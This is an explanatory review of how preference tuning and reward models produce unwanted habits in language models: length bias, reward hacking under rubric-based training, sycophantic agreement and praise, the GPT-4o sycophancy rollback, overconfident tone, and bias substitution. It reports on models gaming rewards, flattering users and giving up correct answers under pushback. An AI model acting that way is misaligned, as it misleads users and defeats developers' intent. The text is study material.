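With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, adding ten tokens to a reply multiplies its probability by 0.37, unless the extra tokens also raise its reward. In the experiments, the new loss kept replies about as long as they were before DPO. Some models trained with a low β and the length terms wrote replies as short as those from ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, and won more comparisons, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and its known bias toward long replies would not have helped the shorter ones.

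The length terms counteract a preference for length whether it comes from the data or the formula, so their success doesn't show which was at fault. Part of the lengthening could come from the same sharpening that turned a 60% preference into a 98% one. Park and colleagues looked for the cause in DPO's implicit reward, the β-scaled log-ratio that replaces a reward model's score. This reward had little or no correlation with length on replies from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variation on the tuned model's own replies. They conclude that the implicit reward is unreliable on replies unlike those in the training data.

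Some of that correlation would probably appear even if raters had no preference about length. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and a tuned model tends to choose tokens that tuning has made more likely, so the terms are positive on average. If each token adds 0.02 before multiplying by β, a 100-token reply gets 2 and a 200-token reply gets 4. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a reward for length made the replies longer.

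A cleaner way to find a fault in the formula is to change the formula and keep the data. *SimPO* (2024) does this with a loss that divides each reply's log-probability by its length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Dividing by the number of tokens turns the sum over tokens into an average per token. With the margin γ, the predicted preference is even only when the chosen reply scores γ higher than the rejected one. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that SimPO, unlike DPO, also has no reference model.

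Suppose every token in two replies has a log-probability of −1. A 50-token reply then has a total of −50 and a 100-token reply a total of −100, but both average −1. If the loss used totals, the model would learn almost nothing from the pair when the short reply was preferred, because that reply would already score 50 higher. When the long reply was preferred, it would start 50 lower, and training would push its probability up strongly. Pairs in which the long reply was preferred would therefore dominate training, even if short replies were preferred just as often.

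In the SimPO experiments, removing the division by length made the reward strongly correlated with length. In pairs where the shorter reply had won, the model still tended to give the longer one a higher probability per token. The formula can therefore create a length bias that the preference data don't explain. Ordinary DPO doesn't have quite the same fault, because it compares each reply's total log-probability with the reference model's, so both replies start with equal rewards. Running DPO on pairs balanced for length would show how much its formula contributes to the bias.

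Dividing by length would not correct a fault in the data. If raters usually choose the longer reply, SimPO still makes the tokens of long replies more probable.

### Rubrics that reward mentioning things

Some developers now use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt, instead of a learned reward model. A language model called the verifier marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. No rater compares two replies, so any preference raters have for length cannot directly make replies longer.

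Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, and its average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that check whether something is present, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", and 8.6% to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content.

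Suppose a reply is scored on ten equally weighted criteria, nine of which require some fact or warning. Adding a paragraph that meets two more of those nine raises the reward by 0.2, and a false statement in that paragraph lowers it by at most 0.1. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that require something to be present, and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those about errors and unwanted content.

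For a given prompt, replies tended to meet more presence criteria at the stages of training where they were longer, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation for the other criteria was almost exactly zero. Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim to have shown a cause. Length and presence scores both rose over training, so they would correlate even if something else drove both. The researchers suggest changing the weights of the criteria next, which would test the cause directly.

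The evidence that the rubric rewarded something other than quality is stronger. Three advanced models compared the trained model's replies with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

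Verifier mistakes may add to the growth in reply length. With a weaker verifier, which often accepted criteria that better models rejected, replies became 4.1 times as long, compared with 2.8 times in the main run. The researchers trained only once in each configuration, so some of the difference could be chance.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the trained model's average reply also grew, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The increase was smaller here, probably because of the prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that HealthBench's greater weight on avoiding errors fits the weaker effects they found there, but that weighting can't explain the smaller increase in length because HealthBench's rubrics weren't used in training.

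### Whether current reward models still favour length

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026) still describes reward models as often scoring long replies highly regardless of helpfulness. For this it cites Singhal and colleagues, whose reward models date from 2023. Results from newer tests are more mixed.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, four of them close to the best available. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they collected a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171. They then had a language model expand the correct answer to about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often before and after the expansion.

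All five models had a length bias, but not all in the same direction. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at ordinary lengths, but often preferred the correct answer when it was longer. Several newer models were instead more likely to choose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. The expanded answers may also have been worse in other ways, such as being harder to follow, in which case some of the lower scores were justified.

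The researchers also scored 64 replies to each of 512 general prompts. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length, ignoring its sign, averaged 0.10 across the five models. The reward models of 2023 had correlations between 0.55 and 0.72. The gap is large, but it isn't a precise measure of change over time, because the prompts and the models writing the replies differed. Length bias persists in current public reward models, but it is weaker and no longer always favours long replies.

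### When the longer reply is better

Some questions need longer answers than others. Someone whose landlord has kept their deposit needs to know the deadline, the evidence to collect and what to write, while someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce needs only one number. If raters prefer a long reply to the deposit question because it contains more of what the person needs, the reward for length is partly a reward for quality, and removing it would make the model worse.

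Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, make this argument and tested it on WebGPT. They compared an ordinary reward model with two attempts to remove length bias. One balanced the training pairs, as Singhal and colleagues had done. The other trained separate outputs for length and quality, then discarded the length output. Their own method keeps both outputs and uses the prompt to decide how much length should count:

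$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here *q* is the quality score, *ℓ* the length score and *w* a weight that depends only on the prompt. The table gives each reward model's accuracy and the length of replies after tuning with it. Before tuning, replies averaged 198 tokens.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors where raters chose the longer reply | Errors on other pairs | Tuned reply, in tokens |
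|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 261 |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | 125 |
| Length output discarded | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | 206 |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | 228 |

Both attempts to remove the length bias more than doubled the errors on pairs in which raters had chosen the longer reply. Weakening a preference for length is almost bound to increase these errors, because a rule that always picks the longer reply makes none. The fall of three to four points in overall accuracy matters more, because it shows that length helped to predict raters' choices, though not why. Raters may have valued the extra content or taken length as a sign of effort.

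Comparing the tuned models' replies gives better evidence about quality. GPT-4o compared replies from the model tuned with balanced pairs with those from the model tuned on the ordinary reward. On prompts where raters had preferred the longer reply, the model tuned with balanced pairs won 20% of comparisons and lost 56%. On the other prompts, it won 30% and lost 34%. Removing the preference for length therefore did more harm where raters had preferred the longer reply, although GPT-4o's own bias toward long replies could have widened the gap.

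A preference for longer replies cannot explain the result for the model that weighted length by prompt. It won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, even though its replies were on average 33 tokens shorter than the ordinary model's. The ordinary reward had apparently favored some length that did not improve the replies. A developer who wanted the best answer to each question would consider it a specification error to reward that length, but not to reward useful detail.

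A uniform penalty removes both parts. Park and colleagues' loss applies the same penalty α to the deposit question as to the question about grams in an ounce. Reward models also rely on several features that correlate with quality, and Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing length alone can lead tuning to exploit another of them, such as a confident tone. Not every model needs a correction. In preliminary experiments, Bu and colleagues found combinations of model and dataset in which tuning didn't exploit length at all.

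## Agreement and praise

A reply can also win comparisons by taking the user's side. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't sure. One reply confirms this wrong guess, and another corrects it. The first is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user against better judgement. A correct reply can also be sycophantic if it opens by calling the question brilliant.

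### Endorsing a claim and praising the person

Agreeing with a false claim makes a reply's content wrong, while praise affects only its tone. The two can occur separately, since a model can reject a claim and still heavily praise the person who made it.

A model that gets a question wrong even when the user offers no opinion is mistaken rather than sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. A capability limit doesn't explain the agreement in those cases, because the model can produce the right answer.

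Praise has no correct answer to check against, so in *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) estimated how much praise each contribution deserved, based on its quality and what one would expect of the person. For example, a five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves more praise than an engineer who does the same. By this measure, praise was excessive in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

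The rate of overpraise depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but in only 0.3% of replies about chemistry, and GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning. The exact percentages are uncertain because people disagree about where encouragement becomes flattery. Two experienced schoolteachers had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.58 with each other and 0.45 on average with the researchers. But the gap between moral reasoning and chemistry is far too wide for such disagreements to explain.

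Sycophancy also varies between models from different companies. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models' replies to people describing conflicts at work or in their personal lives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 each averaged above 4.30 on the framework's scale. Both studies tested finished models, so neither shows which stage of training produced the sycophancy.

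### How a taste for agreement enters the reward

Shapira and colleagues worked out when preference tuning would make a model agree more with false claims. They start with the raters. Only pairs that set an agreeing reply against a correcting one can teach the reward model to favour agreement over correction. For each such pair, take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply, then average over the replies that the reference model would write:

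$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here *y*₁ agrees with the user and *y*₀ corrects them. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and there are enough labels, *B* equals the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones. If raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in every such comparison, this difference is 0.20.

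Agreeing replies can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons. But their average reward relative to a correction, in log-odds, is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or −0.09, because the absurd replies lose by a much larger margin than the plausible ones win by.

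Real raters' preferences may not fit any single set of scores, in which case a small lean in those preferences may not be enough to guarantee a positive reward gap. Suppose all preference rates lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted reward model gets them wrong by two percentage points on average. Shapira and colleagues' bound then guarantees a positive gap only if *B* exceeds 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22, and a 55% preference falls just short of that.

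### When tuning raises agreement

The next step is from the reward to the model. Let *A* be 1 if a reply agrees with the false claim and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of optimization, the inverse of its meaning here. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, their result for the exact solution of the tuning objective is

$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1) - P_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(A,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r/\beta}\right]}$$

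The denominator is always positive, so tuning raises agreement exactly when the covariance is positive. This happens if, among the reference model's own replies, those that agree tend to have a higher value of e^(*r*/β).

When the KL penalty is strong, the condition becomes simpler. If the reference model agrees with a share *p* of false claims and the mean reward gap is Δ, the change is approximately

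$$p\,(1-p)\,\frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when the model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects, because there is then little variation for the reward to act on. With *p* = 20%, a gap of 0.20 and β = 1, the approximation gives a rise of 3.2 percentage points, close to the exact figure of 3.4.

With a weaker penalty, the mean gap can point in the wrong direction. In both rows of the table, the reference model agrees 20% of the time and agreeing replies have the higher average reward.

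| Rewards | Agreement after tuning, β = 1 | Agreement after tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every agreeing reply 0.2, every correction 0 | 23% | 65% |
| Every agreeing reply 0.2, nine in ten corrections 0, the tenth 1 | 21% | under 0.1% |

In the second row, a few excellent corrections dominate when the penalty is weak, because the exponential magnifies high rewards most. A few agreeing replies with very high rewards can likewise make a model sycophantic, even if corrections score better on average. Developers commonly use a weak penalty, so the gap in average reward alone may be a poor guide to how tuning will change their models.

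Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person certainly holds the opinion in it. A developer could test this by having separate groups label the same pairs, which Shapira and colleagues did not do.

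### Tests on reward models and a tuned model

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

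The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The corrections had the higher average score on the other 60 to 70%, so these reward models don't score agreement higher as a general rule.

The two instructions changed more than whether a reply agreed. One told the model not to correct the user or acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which may have made the replies warmer and more certain. Shapira and colleagues say that reward models may score assertive, encouraging or unhedged wording higher whether or not it is accurate, and that they didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for confidence. A paired-rewrite test would help separate the two, with an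 agreeing reply and a correcting reply each written in both a hesitant and a firm tone.

They next tested whether the measured gap predicts the effect of optimization, using best-of-N with a different model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. As N grew, the winning reply agreed with the user more often where the gap had favoured agreement and less often where it had favoured correction.

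Much of this follows from how best-of-N works, because if the reward model scores agreement highly, best-of-N will select replies that agree. The useful finding is that gaps measured on scripted replies carried over to another model's unscripted ones. Sycophancy fell on more prompts than it rose on, so these results don't show that optimization raised it overall.

The fine-tuned model agreed with users more often after PPO than before it, as a specification error would predict. But this comparison covers only one pair of models and one reward, so it can't show that agreement increased because the reward favored it.

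Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that endorses a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops tuning from raising agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of e^(*r*/β) over agreeing and correcting replies. In the first row of the table, the penalty comes to 0.2, exactly the reward gap, and agreement stays at 20%. It doesn't fall below that, so any sycophancy the reference model already had remains.

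They did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a similar agreement score. In full tuning, the developer would need a detector that recognizes both false claims and subtle endorsement of them, and a model optimized against it might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

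On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began a rollback to the previous version on Monday that took about a day.

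OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to its longer account, OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

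Adding a second reward can increase flattery even if the original reward stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 below a plain one, and a second reward based on thumbs ratings scores it 0.5 above. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.14 lower overall. If the two rewards have equal weight, it scores 0.10 higher. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that flatters 20% of the time, the first mixture reduces flattery to 6% and the second raises it to 40%.

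Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when people rate responses to their own prompts. Anthropic's users likewise favoured potentially disempowering conversations.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it appeared to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. The company gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

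OpenAI's intent is unusually clear in this case. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the evidence of intent doesn't rest only on the company's later regret. A capability limit is not a plausible cause, because the previous version of GPT-4o had behaved better and a new system prompt removed much of the problem. Label noise is not a plausible cause either if users tend to approve of agreeable replies, because collecting more ratings would only confirm that preference.

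It is less clear which change was responsible. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an "early assessment", and in neither statement does it report a training run that left out only the thumbs ratings, how much weight the ratings had, or how much sycophancy increased. Each update also involves new post-training and many small adjustments, any of which could have contributed. Restoring the old version reversed all of them at once. A specification error in the combined reward is the best available explanation, but outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the users' taste.

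### Sycophancy before preference tuning

User ratings can't explain sycophancy in a model that has never been through preference tuning, and early studies disagreed about whether such models are sycophantic. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) summarize these studies in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this agreement. A year later, Wei and colleagues found the same behavior in Google's pretrained PaLM models, while the blogger nostalgebraist found little or none in OpenAI's pretrained models.

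A 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. Shapira and colleagues report that the study also analysed preference data and found that replies matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. That result made preference tuning the commonly suspected cause of sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues argue that the earlier researchers were measuring two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release, on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and in the other, the user objected after the model answered.

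The first test measured how strongly a model preferred its answer separately from how far the claim moved that preference, both in log-odds. Suppose a pretrained model prefers the right answer by 1 and the claim shifts it by 1.5 towards the wrong one, so its answer changes. After tuning, it prefers the right answer by 6 and the same claim shifts it by 3, so its answer no longer changes. A simple count of changed answers would make the tuned model look less sycophantic, even though the claim now has twice the effect.

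Every pretrained model already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so some of that effect was not deference.

When the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three pretrained models that the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. The tendency to give up correct answers was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 series, it was strongest at that stage and DPO then reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

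In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tracked three open models with three other tests. The first measures how often a model drops a correct answer under increasingly forceful rebuttals. The second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third averages scores for several kinds of social sycophancy, such as emotional validation and avoiding direct guidance.

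| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
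| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues stress that the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the preference-tuned models' scores. This ratio somewhat understates the effect of preference tuning, because it credits fine-tuning with whatever came from pretraining. On the opinion test, Tülu 3 scored 19.9 points higher than its pretrained version, and 7.2 of those points came from preference tuning. Still, in most of the comparisons, preference tuning raised the score little or not at all.

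The largest late increase came during reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, when OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. This stage did not use preferences, so the increase did not come from a rater's liking for agreement in its reward.

Pretrained models abandoned correct answers far more often in these tests than in those of Yao and colleagues. The forceful rebuttals, some of which included an argument or a citation, and pretrained models' difficulty acting as an assistant may each explain part of the difference. Conclusions about sycophancy before tuning are therefore less certain when they depend on how a model responds to pushback.

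In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), Huang and Cai gave models a short moral story and a prewritten verdict as the model's first answer, and then a user disagreed. Across 741 versions of open models from 30 training histories, the tendency to switch verdicts usually appeared before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the switching rate by 24 percentage points before developers added instruction data late in pretraining, and by 59 points soon after. Later training changed this effect by a median of 11 points, raising it in some models and lowering it in others.

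Post-training can, however, change which stories make a model give way, even if it hardly changes the overall rate. Huang and Cai also recorded which stories made each model switch. Using the version from just after preference tuning to predict these stories for Tülu 3 8B removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for how the model behaved without pressure. Using a different model tuned from the same pretrained model removed only 19%.

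Preference tuning may also have influenced the earlier fine-tuning stage indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that more capable models, themselves preference-tuned, wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data. A student model that imitates their replies could inherit their sycophancy before its own preference tuning begins. In the preference data, chosen replies also scored higher on average than rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy, in all three model families.

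That lean may not be visible in individual pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy in OLMo 3 emerged during DPO, whereas Yang and colleagues measured only small increases. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad examples, including SimPO, produced at least as much sycophancy, so the cause is not specific to the DPO formula. The researchers used an internal measure to find the training examples most likely to be responsible. Removing up to 60,000 of them reduced other unwanted behaviours but had only a weak effect on sycophancy. Deleting every pair that seems to reward flattery might therefore do little to reduce it in the model.

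## Confident tone

An apparent reward for agreement may partly be a reward for sounding sure. A reply can sound more or less sure without changing its answer. For example, a model asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened might write "1932", "certainly 1932" or "I think 1932, but I'm not sure".

A model can also attach a number to its answer, such as "90% sure". *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) distinguishes this from a hedge, which signals doubt in the wording of the answer and is closer to how people talk. Some of the studies below measure wording and others measure stated percentages, and a change in one doesn't establish a change in the other.

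### Confidence and accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 quiz questions and states 80% confidence in each answer. If 80 of the answers are right, the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If only 56 are right, it is overconfident by 24 percentage points. Stating 56% confidence instead would fix this without the model learning any new facts.

A model that said "56% sure" every time would still not help the user decide which answers to check. A second measure, AUROC, shows how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer came with higher confidence than every wrong one.

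An inability to tell which answers are doubtful, which would be a capability limit, is unlikely to fully explain why a model sounds too sure. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* cites work from 2022 that trained GPT-3.5 to state calibrated confidence. In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers look miscalibrated, but that rescaling them by a single factor largely fixed this, so the model had kept much of its information about which answers were doubtful.

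### What raters and reward models penalize

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and weakeners, such as "I think", in models' answers. Models tuned with RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners, while pretrained and instruction-tuned versions used more weakeners. The researchers concluded that RLHF probably introduced the preference for strengtheners.

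The preference data showed that raters were biased against weakeners but, contrary to the researchers' expectation, not in favor of strengtheners. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with strengtheners 0.82 and statements with weakeners −1.86. By those averages, "certainly 1932" would score much lower than "1932".

Low scores for doubt are enough to produce the pattern in the tuned models. Suppose a reference model makes 60% of its statements plainly, 10% with a strengthener and 30% with a weakener. At β = 1, tuning on those average scores would cut strengtheners to 0.7% and weakeners to 0.1%. Both would become rare, but the ratio would shift from three weakeners per strengthener to about five strengtheners per weakener. A user would see hardly any doubt, because 99% of the statements would be plain. This fits a specification error, although Zhou and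 colleagues compared existing models and did not retrain one with a different reward.

Raters may also make mistakes that favour firm replies. A 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that people were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text. A rater who misses an error in a firm reply but catches the same error in a hesitant one will favour the firm reply.

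According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models gave otherwise identical replies higher scores when the replies ended with a higher confidence rating.

Newer reward models still give lower scores to answers that express doubt. In 2026 Fein and colleagues tested the same five public reward models they had checked for length bias. They began some answers with "The answer is" and others with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

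This comparison is close to an ideal paired rewrite because only the opening words differ. But it used only one hedge, on questions with definite answers, so it doesn't show how a reward model would treat a doctor's "probably".

Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, since a hedge makes a right answer less useful. Suppose a hedge lowers an answer's value to the user by 0.2 when the answer is right and raises it by 0.5 when the answer is wrong, because it prompts them to check. A model should then hedge whenever it has more than a 29% chance of being wrong. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores in both cases, hedging always reduces the expected reward, however doubtful the answer.

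### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Hedges take up space, so a penalty on length can change how sure a model sounds. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already tuned, with GRPO on general prompts. The reward was the score from a Skywork reward model, one of the five in the hedging test, minus a charge for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

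Here |*y*| is the reply's length in tokens, so at λ = 8 ten extra tokens add a penalty of 0.8. The researchers trained with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each. They then gave the models 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
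|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned after pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty worked as intended on length, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But the penalty also widened the gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy, from 24 points at λ = 0 to 43 at λ = 8. Accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by only 4. Stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

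Results varied widely between seeds. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The changes at λ = 4 are in the same direction, but they could be due to chance.

Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Ordinary preference tuning therefore did not cause overconfidence in this set-up, even though reward models of this kind give higher scores to confident answers. This doesn't rule out preference tuning as a cause of overconfidence in general. The model was already overconfident by 25 points when the experiment began, and Meta's earlier tuning may have contributed to that. The new training was also short, at 600 steps. Hosking and colleagues reported that RLHF made replies more assertive than another form of preference tuning did, but the models they compared also differed in starting points and training data.

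Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change under the penalty to the reward model giving confident replies higher scores. Once the penalty for length is too large, they argue, training increases reward by making replies more confident instead. They did not directly test whether the reward model's scoring of confidence caused the change. A simpler explanation is that a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" uses about ten tokens, so the penalty directly discourages hedging. Exempting hedges from the token count would help to separate the two explanations.

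Neither explanation easily accounts for the lost accuracy, which makes up most of the gap. The researchers didn't measure whether the penalized models declined to answer more often, which could have lowered their accuracy scores, but they consider this unlikely.

### How removing one reward strengthens another habit

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of failure reward bias substitution. A developer stops the reward from favouring one unwanted feature, and tuning then changes another feature that is correlated with the first.

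Two features are enough to show how this works. Measure length and confidence in standard deviations from the reference model's average. Suppose that the reward model gives 1 point per unit of each, that β is 1, and that the reference model's longer replies are less confident because they contain more hedges, with a correlation of −0.5. If both features follow a normal distribution, the exact solution of the tuning objective gives these averages:

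| | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for length and confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward for confidence only | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Confidence doubles although its own reward has not changed. The reward for length had been holding confidence down by favouring long replies, which contained more hedges. Removing it takes away that counterweight. In general, if the correction removes a reward of *a* points per unit of length, and *ρ* is the correlation between length and confidence, average confidence changes by

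$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho\, a}{\beta}$$

With a correlation of +0.5, the same correction would lower confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. The side effect therefore depends on how the features are correlated in the reference model's replies, and a smaller β makes the effect larger.

Length is also correlated with sycophancy in real replies. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the post. Penalizing length might therefore encourage endorsement, although the models' tendency to give way under pushback did not change significantly in the training experiment.

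### Why a fixed test set can't identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues sort the outcomes of a correction by whether it helps or harms the quality the developer cares about, and by whether it changes other unwanted features.

| Effect on true quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| No change | No effect | Neutral substitution |
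| Worsens | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies, for example by counting how often it picks the better one. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the test records the true quality of every reply.

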